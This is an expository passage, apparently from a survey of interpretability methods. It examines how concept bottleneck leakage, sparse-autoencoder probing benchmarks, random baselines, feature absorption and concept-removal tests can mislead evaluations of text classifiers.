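It typically arises when the bottleneck uses soft values, such as probabilities, where hard values would be only 0 or 1. Suppose that one concept is "mentions an actor" and that every review in the test set does mention one. The concept predictor happens to output 0.9 for favourable reviews and 0.8 for unfavourable ones. Rounded to hard values, the concept is always 1 and reveals nothing about the verdict, but the soft values give the verdict away every time. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the leak as the information that the soft values ĉ add about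 the label y once the hard values c are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

If the two kinds of review are equally common, the example gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is the entire label.

Earlier work had observed leakage in bottlenecks whose concept and label stages train together, which leads the concept stage to pass on any information that helps predict the label. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) gives a more general cause. A soft value also records how far an example lies from the concept's boundary, and several such distances together show where the example lies relative to others. Soft values therefore helped predict the label even when the concepts were irrelevant to the task, and leakage grew with the number of random concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that concepts that experts had specified in advance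 did not appear to correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

Leakage does not lower accuracy and often raises it, so the prediction score does not reveal it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a way to measure leakage using true concept labels. The method ranks the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the task label, weakest first, and then trains classifiers on the first concept, the first two, and so on. The weakest concepts should predict very little. If their learned values predict the task label better than their true values do, the difference is leakage. The extra information can be about the task label or about other concepts, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) explicitly distinguishes the two.

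*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests image classifiers for leakage in two further ways. The first is to retrain the model after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so that the labels no longer match the images. A model that still classifies well must be getting its information some other way. The second is to replace the predicted concept values with the true ones, which lowers accuracy if the model was relying on anything else. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage. The label-free bottleneck, an earlier design that needs no human concept labels, leaked strongly because its final layer gets information about the class from continuous concept values.

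The simplest remedy for leakage is to round the concept values before they reach the label predictor. The 2024 paper on tree-based inspection proposes using decision trees to find and control leakage. However, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that forcing the label predictor to use only the bottleneck can substantially reduce performance.

These remedies are hard to apply to discovered concepts. A cluster or an SAE feature has no true value to compare with until someone names it, and the name may be wrong. Rounding doesn't help with codebook vectors, because each assignment is already all-or-nothing. Nearly all the words assigned to Garg and colleagues' vector 137 came from negative reviews, so naming it "film marketing" would leave out most of the information the vector carries about the label.

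### CB-LLM puts the label into its training targets

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, adapted the label-free design to text. Their method, CB-LLM, builds a classifier in five steps:

1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, which gave 216 concepts for the four topics of AG News.
2. A sentence-embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers, scores how similar each training text is to each concept.
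3. A correction sets a text's score to zero for every concept that ChatGPT listed under a different class. It also zeroes negative scores.
4. RoBERTa or GPT-2, with a concept layer on top, learns to reproduce the corrected scores.
5. A linear layer learns to predict the class from the concept values, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.

The correction relies on the true class of each training text. Consider a Business article about a football club's shares that also reports the score of Saturday's match. If "match results" is on the Sports list, its target for this article becomes zero, although the article plainly contains one. Sun and colleagues present the step as a way to fix concept scores that don't align with human reasoning. It also has a large effect on accuracy:

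| Dataset | CB-LLM without correction | CB-LLM with correction | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film sentiment) | 90.12% | 94.07% | 94.62% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.12% | 98.06% | 97.78% |
| AG News (topic) | 90.09% | 94.53% | 95.08% |
| DBpedia (14 categories) | 98.31% | 99.28% | 99.17% |

These are real test accuracies, because the finished classifier never sees the label of a test text. But after the correction, all of a training text's non-zero targets belong to a single class, so the targets reveal the label. The concept layer learns to recognise the class and to activate the concepts on that class's list. A layer that recognised the class equally well but activated every concept on the list equally would have the same accuracy, without distinguishing "match results" from "player transfers".

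Besides measuring accuracy, Sun and colleagues had crowd workers rate, from 1 to 5, how well each concept's name matched the texts on which the concept was most active, a measure they call "activation faithfulness". CB-LLM averaged 4.12, compared with 2.75 for a baseline whose concept labels came from a language model. On AG News the scores were 4.53 and 2.73, while on SST2 both methods scored 3.47. Unlike the accuracy figures, these ratings are evidence that the names fit the texts where the concepts are strongest, but they don't show how the classifier uses the concepts.

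They also switched off the concept "Overpriced" in the Yelp classifier, which changed its predictions for 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 2,162 of these reviews, or 79 percent, complained about high prices. It may have misjudged some of the other 564, but they are also what one would expect if "Overpriced" had absorbed other signs of a bad review. Sun and colleagues mention the number of effective concepts, a measure from work on images, as a possible safeguard against leakage. It also makes comparisons between different bottlenecks fairer.

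### Five sets of concepts for one classifier

CB-LLM is a new classifier, so its accuracy doesn't measure how well its concepts explain an existing one. To measure that, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, compared five methods for extracting 20 concepts from each of several classifiers that were already trained.

Le Bail and colleagues' own method, ClassifSAE, trains a sparse autoencoder on the sentence vectors of the classification dataset. The autoencoder has twice as many features as the sentence vector has numbers, and uses only the ten strongest for any text. A small classifier is trained alongside it to reproduce the original model's label from a chosen subset of the features. This training moves information about the task into the subset, which supplies the final concepts. The remaining features help to rebuild the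 rest of the vector. A penalty discourages any feature from being active on more than a tenth of the texts, because Le Bail and colleagues had found that some features were active on almost every text and largely duplicated one another.

Recovery accuracy measures completeness as the share of texts on which the model keeps its own label when its sentence vector is replaced by one rebuilt from the 20 concepts. Yeh and colleagues' measure instead counts agreement with the human label. In one example, an AG News article labelled Sports reports that Lithuania beat the United States at Olympic basketball, but a fine-tuned Pythia model classified it as World. ClassifSAE found three active concepts, two for Sports and one for World, and traced the World concept to the tag "(AFP) AFP", left by the news agency. That World concept counts toward recovery accuracy because it helps reproduce the model's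 mistake.

The other two scores cover removal and coherence. Le Bail and colleagues delete one concept at a time and count how many labels flip among the texts where it was active. For coherence, they take the texts that activate a concept, convert each to a list of numbers with a separate sentence-embedding model, and average the cosine similarity between pairs. Applied to a BERT model fine-tuned on AG News, the five methods compare as follows:

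| Method | Recovery accuracy | Labels flipped by removal | Coherence | Texts on which an average concept is active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent component analysis | 99.80% | 0.57% | 0.063 | 100% |
| HI-Concept | 99.72% | 53.03% | 0.111 | 34% |
| ConceptSHAP | 99.58% | 11.35% | 0.123 | 26% |
| ClassifSAE | 99.14% | 14.27% | 0.157 | 10% |
| Ordinary SAE | 98.63% | 0.92% | 0.130 | 24% |

Recovery accuracy differs little between the methods, and the method with the best recovery has the worst results for removal and coherence. Independent component analysis almost demonstrates the scrambling argument. In its standard form, it keeps the 20 directions of greatest variance and then mixes them to make the resulting components as independent as possible. Any other invertible mixture of the same 20 components would rebuild the same sentence vectors and recover the same 99.80 percent of labels.

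The coherence figure is low partly because of how coherence is measured. Independent components are almost never exactly zero, so every text counts as active, and the measured similarity is close to that of randomly paired texts. The removal figures also need care, because training HI-Concept explicitly rewards concepts whose removal changes the output. Even with these caveats, recovery accuracy does not predict the other columns in the table.

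ClassifSAE was also trained to predict labels, which partly explains its high recovery accuracy. Examples that Le Bail and colleagues show from a GPT-J model suggest that this training did not collapse the concepts into one per topic, since they include separate concepts for technology corporations and for cybersecurity and spam. Recovery accuracy would have been the same if the concepts had collapsed.

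### Six news classifiers with nearly the same accuracy

Ranjbar and colleagues compared several kinds of concept model on AG News. Their design attaches a small module to each of RoBERTa's 12 layers. Each module produces 56 concept values, and the classifier predicts the topic from all 672. They trained one version together with RoBERTa and another on top of a frozen RoBERTa already fine-tuned on the task. As a control, they trained similar modules only to predict the topic, without the penalties that encourage a few distinct concepts per text.

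Besides accuracy, the table gives label purity and the ablation gap. To compute the gap, Ranjbar and colleagues zero the concept values that most support a prediction, measure how far the probability of the predicted topic falls, and subtract the fall caused by zeroing the same number of randomly chosen values. The completeness ratio applies Yeh and colleagues' formula to the reported accuracies, with fine-tuned RoBERTa as the reference and 25 percent as chance, and is not from Ranjbar and colleagues' paper. For the control, the ratio is (0.9407 − 0.25) / (0.9484 − 0.25) = 0.989.

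| Model | Accuracy | Completeness ratio | Label purity | Ablation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa, no concepts | 94.84% | 1 (reference) | none | none |
| Control without concept penalties | 94.07% | 0.989 | 0.470 | 0.049 |
| Concept modules trained with RoBERTa | 94.41% | 0.994 | 0.510 | 0.395 |
| Concept modules on frozen RoBERTa | 95.08% | 1.003 | 0.385 | 0.426 |
| CB-LLM | 94.53% | 0.996 | 0.820 | 0.309 |
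| HI-Concept | 94.69% | 0.998 | 0.427 | 0.830 |

The ratio runs from about 0.99 to 1.00, so by this standard all five concept models are essentially complete. However, they were trained separately and are not explanations of the RoBERTa in the first row. Two classifiers can both be 95 percent accurate and make different mistakes, in which case neither explains the other. The ratio shows only that forcing predictions through concepts barely reduced accuracy on this dataset.

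The most accurate model has the lowest purity. Accuracy varies by only one percentage point across the models, or about 77 of the 7,600 test articles, while the ablation gap varies by a factor of 17. The clearest comparison is between the control and the version trained together with RoBERTa, where adding the concept penalties changed accuracy by a third of a point but made the ablation gap eight times as large. The penalties also cut redundancy, the average correlation between concepts, from 0.453 to 0.204. The control spreads its evidence over hundreds of overlapping values, so deleting the most supportive ones has little effect.

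The other columns don't measure quality either. CB-LLM's purity of 0.820 is unsurprising because the method assigns each concept to a class and then zeroes it on training texts from other classes. Low purity doesn't rule out sensible concepts, as the example of corporate takeovers showed, and a large ablation gap can mean that a model has concentrated all its information in a few values. HI-Concept has the largest gap and also the highest redundancy, 0.671. Still, accuracy doesn't track any of these properties here, so it isn't a useful substitute for measuring them.

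### Low accuracy is still informative

A defender of the prediction score can accept these criticisms and still argue that the score is more useful for rejecting concepts than for approving them. Scrambling the concepts or giving them silly names doesn't lower the accuracy of the best linear probe. So if accuracy falls well below the model's own, the concept values have probably lost information the task needs.

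Ranjbar and colleagues' results on GoEmotions support this reply. Each text in this dataset can carry any of 28 emotion labels, many of them rare. Performance was measured by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed labels and false alarms. Average F1 across the labels fell from 0.523 for fine-tuned RoBERTa to 0.459 for the concept model trained with it. The average drop was 0.124 for labels with fewer than 100 test examples, but only 0.029 for those with at least 500. "Embarrassment" fell from 0.492 to 0.290, and "relief" from 0.259 to 0.068, although the score for "relief" is very unstable because it has only 11 test examples. An auditor would learn from these results that the concepts are a poor guide to how the model handles rare emotions. Results for the same design on AG News, which has four common topics, did not reveal this problem.

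Two comparisons suggest that the information is missing because the model learned the task and the concepts at the same time. The control without concept penalties did no better on GoEmotions (0.451), so the penalties were probably not the cause. The number of concept values probably wasn't either, since the version on frozen RoBERTa had just as many and scored 0.509.

Low accuracy can also come from a weak probe. In Yeh and colleagues' odd-or-even example, a linear probe would do no better than chance even with every feature available, because no weighted sum of the features separates odd counts from even ones. Yeh and colleagues avoid this by using a two-layer network to rebuild the hidden states. The size of a shortfall can also be misleading about how many concepts are missing. In the same example, a set that lacks one concept out of a hundred scores zero, as does a set that lacks all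 of them.

Accuracy also depends on which concepts the evaluators keep. On a tweet-sentiment task with Llama 3.1, Le Bail and colleagues recovered only 70.5 percent of the model's labels from 20 features of an ordinary SAE, compared with about 93 percent from ClassifSAE. Both methods explain the same model, so the ordinary SAE's 20 features omit some information about its labels. That information may have been in the SAE's other features, which the evaluation set to zero, so the result is evidence against the selection of features more than against the SAE as a whole.

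Before correction, CB-LLM scored 90.09 percent on AG News, five points below fine-tuned RoBERTa. The gap suggested that the 216 concepts left out something important or that the embedding model had scored them badly. Adding concepts or improving the scoring would have addressed those faults. The correction instead used the class labels to close most of the gap, so the final score of 94.53 percent can't show whether the original concepts were sufficient.

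## Sparse probing: how few features are enough to predict a label

Scrambling a set of concepts doesn't lower the accuracy of a linear probe that can read all of them, because the probe can undo the mixing. Sparse probing prevents this by letting the probe read only a small number k of features, such as 1 or 5. If the information about the label is spread over hundreds of features, the probe can no longer recover it.

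Suppose a dictionary has 400 features, and the average activity of one of them, "negative verdict", differs by four standard deviations between negative and positive reviews. A probe that reads only this feature, with its threshold halfway between the two averages, is right 97.7 percent of the time. If we rotate the 400 features at random, and the noise was independent and equally strong in all of them, a typical new feature differs between the two kinds of review by only 4/√400 = 0.2 standard deviations. A probe that reads it is right 54 percent of the time. The best of the 400 new features gives about 63 percent accuracy, and the best five together give about 73 percent. A probe that reads all 400 is still right 97.7 percent of the time.

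A high score at small k is therefore evidence that a few features are active on roughly the right texts, but it doesn't show why. A feature for the agency tag "(AFP)", like the one found in the ClassifSAE experiment, could help a probe recognise World news even though it is unrelated to the subject of the articles.

### The SAEBench procedure

The most widely used version of the test is in SAEBench, the benchmark that Karvonen and colleagues built for sparse autoencoders. For each yes-or-no task, it has five steps:

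1. Cut every text to 128 tokens, run it through the language model, and encode the hidden state of each token with the SAE. Skip padding and special markers.
2. Average each feature's activity over the tokens, which gives one list of feature values per text.
3. Compare each feature's mean value on positive and negative training texts, and keep the k features with the largest difference.
4. Fit a logistic regression to those k values.
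5. Measure its accuracy on texts that it has not seen.

The 35 tasks come from five datasets, and each has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts. The AG News tasks include deciding whether an article is about sports, and the Amazon review tasks cover both sentiment and product category. The other three datasets cover professions in short biographies, the languages of European Parliament proceedings, and programming languages on GitHub. Karvonen and colleagues report results for k of 1, 2 and 5 but concentrate on k = 1, because a concept is easiest to understand when it corresponds to a single feature.

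The third step is deliberately simple. Earlier work had found that ranking features by their difference in means performs about as well as more elaborate selection methods. But the rule scores each feature separately, so at k = 5 it can pick five near-copies of the same feature and miss another that would add new information.

A probe on k individual numbers from the hidden state scored 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and all the SAEs in the benchmark did better. This is a success for SAEs, since the individual numbers in a hidden state are the obvious alternative to learned features. But the SAEs' scores fell within a narrow range, so the test did little to distinguish one design from another.

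Noise also makes it harder to tell which SAE is better. Chanin ran the test five times on one SAE, changing only the random seed. He calculated that the scores of two SAEs, each tested once, would have to differ by 0.035 at k = 1, or 0.012 at k = 5, for us to be reasonably confident that one was better. A later version of the test, with 113 tasks and a more carefully tuned probe, lowered the threshold at k = 1 to 0.004.

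Chance in training the SAE also affects the results. Chanin compared four variants of one SAE design, training each from three random starting points. At k = 1 on the original tasks, a different variant scored best for each starting point. The ranking at k = 1 was also negatively correlated with the ranking at k = 10 (−0.4). A researcher who trained each variant only once would be choosing the best one mostly by chance.

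### Comparing SAE probes with ordinary probes

Someone who wanted to classify reviews would train a probe on the whole hidden state rather than on one or five of its raw numbers. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares probes on SAE features with probes on the full hidden state, using the collection of 113 datasets that SAEBench later adopted.

An SAE computes its features from the hidden state x, so they can't contain information about the label that x lacks. In the notation used earlier, I(Y; f(x)) ≤ I(Y; x). SAE features could still make learning easier. If one feature already isolates the concept, a probe should need fewer examples to find it than when searching thousands of dimensions. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore expected SAEs to help most when data were scarce or unreliable.

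The main experiments used hidden states from the last token of each text in Gemma-2-9B, and were repeated on Llama-3.1-8B. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 features, chosen by difference in means, as in SAEBench. The baselines were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, all trained directly on the hidden states.

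With so many methods and datasets, SAE probes were bound to win on some datasets by luck. To guard against this, Kantamneni and colleagues tried every method, as a practitioner might, kept the one with the best validation score, and measured it on the test set. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options and compared the AUCs, where AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

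With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no average gain when the training set was cut to as few as two examples or when one class was made rare. When up to half of the training labels were wrong, the validation scores became unreliable, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression and found that it did no better.

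SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. In one such task, probes were trained to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and then tested on sentences in another language. The eight features with the largest difference in means included one for mentions of living rooms and one that a language model described as "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on the test sentences by 0.024. The dictionary contained the right concept, but the selection rule also picked features that happened to correlate with the label in the training data.

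These results are strong evidence against using current SAEs to build a better classifier for a known label. They are weaker evidence about the features themselves, because an SAE probe with 16 sensible features can lose to a probe on 3,584 numbers simply by having fewer inputs.

### Which words the probe can see

Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reporting that classifiers built on SAE features from Gemma models did better than those built on hidden states. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out in their October 2026 survey that the baselines in these comparisons used the last token's hidden state.

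That choice matters because pooling combines information from many tokens. In the invented review from earlier, a probe on the last token can use "the plot drags" only if attention has carried information about that complaint to the last token. A probe that pools SAE features over the whole review can use the complaint where it occurs. If the pooled probe performs better, the reason may be the pooling rather than the SAE.

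Kantamneni and colleagues also tested pooled SAE probes, which initially looked promising. Most of the apparent advantage disappeared when they added baselines that pool ordinary hidden states with attention, meaning that the probe learns how much weight to give each token.

Lamsiyah and colleagues advise against attributing the whole disagreement to pooling, because both groups examined it. The two studies also differ in other ways, and settling the matter would require an experiment with the same model, data, feature selection and classifier. Until someone runs it, the safest conclusion is that, within Kantamneni and colleagues' study, a better baseline removed most of the gain.

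### How much twenty features retain

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) report figures on pooling and on the number of features. They trained probes on AG News, SST-2 (film sentiment), Amazon reviews and a set of texts labelled by emotion. Each probe had to choose among all of a dataset's labels, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time on AG News. They selected features by how much information whether the feature was active gave about the label, and averaged the selected features' activity over the first 64 tokens.

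The table shows accuracy averaged over the four tasks. All but one of the columns use the average over tokens, and the other uses only the last token of texts of up to 128 tokens.

| Model | 1 feature | 20 features | 20 features, last token | 100 features | 20 random features | Full hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 59.1% | 75.1% | 63.5% | 79.0% | 47.8% | 80.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 56.4% | 78.8% | 65.1% | 82.6% | 46.8% | 83.9% |
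| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2% | 79.4% | 71.2% | 83.3% | 45.5% | 86.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.2% | 78.9% | 67.7% | 82.0% | 46.7% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7% | 79.8% | 69.1% | 83.9% | 47.1% | 86.4% |

Twenty features selected from dictionaries of thousands come within about 5 to 7 points of the full hidden state. Twenty features drawn at random from those that are active at all do much worse, and worse even than a single selected feature. So the label information is concentrated in a small part of the dictionary. Scores for a single feature are low partly because one number can hardly separate four topics, especially with a linear rule. SAEBench avoids this problem by turning topics into yes-or-no questions.

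Using the last token instead of the average over tokens lowers scores by 8 to 14 points in these models. That drop is larger than the gap between probes on 20 features and probes on the full hidden state, so averaging for one and not the other could easily reverse the result.

On AG News alone, 20 features scored between 77 and 83 percent. The word-counting classifier described earlier scored about 89 percent. The comparison isn't quite fair, since that classifier was trained on 120,000 articles and these probes on at most 8,000. Still, 20 features evidently don't capture everything an article's vocabulary reveals about its topic.

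### A defect that the probes did not detect

Delisle and Tan mainly study a fault in SAE training that barely shows up in probing accuracy. Language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at certain tokens. In the middle layers of the models they studied, these values put 70 to 99.9 percent of the variation in hidden states along a single direction.

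A single dominant direction can make an SAE look much better than it is. In GPT-2, the dominant direction accounts for 97 percent of the variance. If an SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly but misses 14 percent of the remaining variance, the unexplained share is about 0.14 × 0.03 = 0.0042, and the researcher can report that the SAE explains 99.6 percent of the variance.

The direction also makes features unstable, because an SAE can rebuild it from many different combinations of features and each training run learns a different one. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much setting each one to zero worsened the model's next-word predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no close match in a second SAE trained from a different random start.

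Removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards fixed this. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent, but average probing accuracy with 20 features changed by less than one point in every model.

This is probably because the dominant direction has little to do with the labels. A probe using only this direction scored 38 to 40 percent across the four tasks, and removing the direction from the full hidden state hardly changed the accuracy of a probe on that state. A rule that selects features for their information about sentiment or topic will rarely choose features that mainly reconstruct this direction. Sparse probing is therefore robust to massive activations. This is convenient for classification, but it limits the score as a way to evaluate a dictionary, because a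 dictionary can have a serious fault in its most influential features and keep the same score.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Delisle and Tan's baseline used 20 features picked at random from a trained dictionary. A stricter baseline is to randomize the dictionary itself and still select the best features for the task. Chanin did this by replacing the weights of a 16,000-feature SAE with random numbers and adjusting its threshold so that about as many features were active as before. On three datasets, including AG News, the trained SAE scored 0.858 at k = 5 and the random one scored 0.744. If guessing gives 0.5, the random SAE's margin over guessing was about two thirds of the trained SAE's.

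In another test, Chanin kept the trained encoder but shuffled the decoder, so that each feature was paired with another feature's direction. The score was almost unchanged, at 0.857, because sparse probing uses only the encoder, to see when a feature is active. A feature that was active on exactly the negative reviews would get a perfect score even if its decoder direction represented baseball. Sparse probing therefore can't support any claim about the effect of adding that direction to a hidden state or removing it.

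This also changes how to read a widely quoted result. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 features while holding some parts at their random starting values. Their abstract reports that these SAEs match fully trained ones on sparse probing, with 0.69 against 0.72. The full results for one SAE design on two layers of Gemma-2-2B are less uniform:

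| Version of the SAE | Layer 12, k = 1 | Layer 12, k = 5 | Layer 19, k = 1 | Layer 19, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.806 | 0.900 |
| Random decoder | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.730 | 0.818 |
| Decoder held close to its random start | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.758 | 0.823 |
| Random encoder | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.722 | 0.812 |

The 0.69 score comes from the SAE with a random decoder, but its encoder was trained, and the probe uses only the encoder's output. The SAE with a random encoder, which scored 0.638, is therefore the better baseline for this test. Even the random-decoder SAE trails the fully trained SAE by more at layer 19, where the gap at k = 1 is 0.076 instead of 0.029. Across all the designs and models with repeated runs, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons, so "match" is too strong a word.

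Even so, the random encoder did far better than guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of features will correlate with a concept by chance. Averaging over words probably helps too, because it cancels much of the variation between individual words and keeps the topic or tone they share. A probing score of 0.73 at k = 5 may therefore mean very little until a researcher compares it with the score of a random encoder that has the same number of features and the same sparsity.

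### Language models with random weights

Another baseline trains the SAE as usual but randomises the language model. If an SAE scores equally well on a model that has never learned anything, those scores can't show that it has found something the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on normal Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of them.

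The automated interpretability score and how accurately the SAE rebuilt the hidden states often did not distinguish trained models from their randomised versions. To produce the interpretability score, a language model writes a description of each feature, and a language model then uses that description to predict where the feature is active. The interpretability scores of trained and randomised versions overlapped in the largest of these models but were further apart in small ones. A control in which every occurrence of a word received new random numbers scored close to chance.

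That control suggests that the high scores come from features that are active on one particular word, which are easy to describe. An SAE can find such features in the randomised models because a given word still enters the network as the same list of numbers each time. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. The spread grew in later layers of the normal models, as one would expect if features became more abstract, but generally stayed low in the randomised models.

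These results concern descriptions and reconstruction, so they don't show how well sparse probing would work on a randomised model. On AG News, single-word features would probably do quite well, because words like "coach", "striker" and "innings" identify many of the sports articles, and detecting them doesn't require a trained language model. A topic score from a randomised model would show how much of the trained model's score comes from vocabulary alone.

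### Feature splitting and absorption

Low scores need to be interpreted as carefully as high ones, because a dictionary can score lower when its concepts are finer than the labels. Larger SAEs tend to split a general feature into several specific ones. Suppose a small SAE has one feature for sports, while a larger one has separate features for football, baseball, tennis, golf and cycling. Suppose also that every feature is perfectly accurate, half of the test articles are about sports, and each of the five sports accounts for a fifth of the sports articles.

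With the small SAE, a probe scores 100 percent at k = 1. With the larger one, a probe at k = 1 can recognise only one sport. It correctly classifies the fifth of the sports articles that cover that sport and all the articles on other subjects, for an accuracy of 60 percent. Accuracy rises to 70 percent at k = 2 and 100 percent at k = 5. Most readers would find the larger SAE more informative, yet it looks much worse on the measure that Karvonen and colleagues emphasise.

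Chanin's repeated runs may show a slight effect of this. On SAEBench's original tasks, an SAE with 16,000 features scored 0.756 at k = 1, and one with 65,000 features for the same layer scored 0.722. The gap narrowed from 0.034 to 0.019 at k = 5, as it would if the larger SAE had split some concepts. But on the 113 tasks, both SAEs scored 0.763 at k = 1, so any effect depends heavily on the choice of labels.

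Feature absorption, described earlier, stops a general feature from activating on some examples of its concept when a more specific concept implies it. Let s be the direction for sports and b the direction for what is specific to baseball. A baseball article then has the hidden state s + b. A dictionary with the features s and b needs two active features to reconstruct this state, while a dictionary with s and a combined feature s + b needs only one. Both reconstruct it exactly, but SAE training favours the second because it penalises feature activity. The feature that looks like "sports" then does not activate on baseball articles.

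If a tenth of sports articles are about baseball, the damaged feature still gives 95 percent accuracy at k = 1 in a balanced test. At k = 2, the probe can add the baseball feature and reach 100 percent. Splitting can lower accuracy by many points without misleading anyone, but absorption lowers it only slightly when the exceptions are rare, even though it would badly mislead someone who relied on the feature to find every sports article.

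Because the probing score doesn't separate these cases, Karvonen and colleagues measure absorption with a task in which the right answer is obvious: the first letter of a word. They train an ordinary probe to find the direction for, say, "starts with S", and use sparse probing to find the SAE's main feature for that letter. If adding another feature improves the F1 score by more than 0.03, they treat it as a legitimate split and add it to the main group. They then look for words on which the main group falls short and other features supply the missing part of the direction. The absorption score is the share that those other features supply:

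absorption = (contribution of other features) / (contribution of other features + contribution of main features)

Absorption got worse in larger dictionaries for almost every SAE design. The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns general and specific features at several levels at once and got only slightly worse. It also did best on sparse probing at the usual levels of sparsity. However, the highest scores at k = 1 came from SAEs of the oldest design with unusually many active features, and other designs did better on absorption. Someone who picked a dictionary by its k = 1 score alone could end up with one whose features more often fail to activate when they should.

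### Known labels and unknown concepts

All of these tests begin with a label that somebody already has. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng et al., 2025) objects to this. On this view, a researcher who wants to detect negative reviews and has thousands of labelled examples should train an ordinary classifier. An SAE is useful when the researcher doesn't yet know what to look for, for example what distinguishes the negative reviews that a model gets wrong. Its features might suggest sarcasm, or plot summaries that contain violent words, and the researcher could then test each idea.

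If Peng and colleagues are right, much of the evidence from Kantamneni and colleagues doesn't test what SAEs are useful for. An SAE could do worse than logistic regression on all 113 datasets and still be the better source of new ideas, since logistic regression can't find a category that nobody has labelled. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly recommend starting with a well-tuned supervised probe when the target is known, and find SAEs more compelling when one set of features can help answer many different questions.

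The reply does not show that SAEs are good at discovery, though, and the existing evidence is mixed. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried more exploratory tasks, such as finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data. SAEs looked promising at first, but simple methods without SAEs achieved similar results. The experiments with random dictionaries and random models also call for caution, because a feature can be easy to describe without reflecting anything the model learned. To test Peng and colleagues' position fairly, researchers would start without labels, use an SAE and a simpler method to propose patterns in the same texts, then collect new texts and count how many of each method's patterns held up.

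## Removal tests: how far accuracy falls when a concept is taken out

A removal test edits the sentence vector, unlike a prediction score, so it can show whether a classifier depends on a concept. Three related methods have been tested this way on some or all of the movie reviews, Jigsaw and AG News: LACOAT, the clustering method of Yu and colleagues (2024); CLVQ-VAE, the two-layer codebook method of Garg and colleagues; and VQLC, the single-layer codebook method of Yu and colleagues (2026). Xuemin Yu and Hassan Sajjad worked on all three, and LACOAT is a baseline in both later papers, but the removal test differs in each paper.

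### Which concept to remove

Each method has hundreds of concepts to choose from, and the researcher removes the one that belongs to the most influential word in the text. LACOAT and CLVQ-VAE find that word with integrated gradients. A gradient measures how much the model's score for its predicted label would change if one input number changed slightly. The method starts from an input of zeros, moves in small steps to the real text (500 steps in LACOAT), and averages the gradient along the way:

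influence of input i = xᵢ × (average of ∂F(αx)/∂xᵢ as α goes from 0 to 1)

Here x is the input and F is the model's score for the predicted label. A word's influence is the total over its numbers.

Averaging the gradients matters when one word's effect depends on another. In the invented review, suppose "fall" and "flat" each have the value 1 and the score is their product, so the phrase counts only if both words are present. At the full text, both gradients are 1, so without averaging, each word would get credit for the whole score. Along the path from zero, the gradients rise steadily from 0 to 1 and average ½, so each word gets half the credit and the two halves add up to the score.

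LACOAT next assigns the influential word to a cluster, using a logistic regression trained to reproduce the clustering. On held-out hidden states from the last layer of the sentiment RoBERTa, this classifier ranked the right cluster first 71 percent of the time and in its top five 96 percent of the time. Yu and colleagues attribute the errors to hidden states lying close together in that layer. Most clusters there come from reviews with a single label, so removing a neighbouring cluster by mistake would often remove one associated with the same label. The codebook methods need no such classifier, because they assign each hidden state to the nearest codebook vector.

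In the last layer, the "most influential word" is usually the classification marker, which LACOAT groups with the markers of similar reviews. The concept that LACOAT removes from a sentence vector is therefore an average of other sentence vectors. For the last layer, VQLC skips the influence calculation and always uses the marker in BERT and RoBERTa, or the final token in Llama-2 and Qwen2.5.

CLVQ-VAE works lower in the network and traces influence back to the input words. If "flat" had the most influence in the invented review, the researcher would look up the codebook vector for "flat" at layer 8 and remove it from the marker's hidden state at that layer.

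### LACOAT: subtracting a cluster's average

Yu and colleagues (2024) subtract the cluster's average v from the last-layer sentence vector x, and the model's own output layer predicts the label again. As a control, they subtract five random vectors of the same length as v, one at a time, and average the results. For RoBERTa they report:

| Task | Accuracy before | After removing the concept | After removing a random vector | Labels flipped by the concept | Labels flipped by a random vector |
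|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie sentiment | 96.31% | 55.91% | 96.09% | 43.98% | 0.14% |
| Toxicity | 91.55% | 51.78% | 91.93% | 46.44% | 0.13% |
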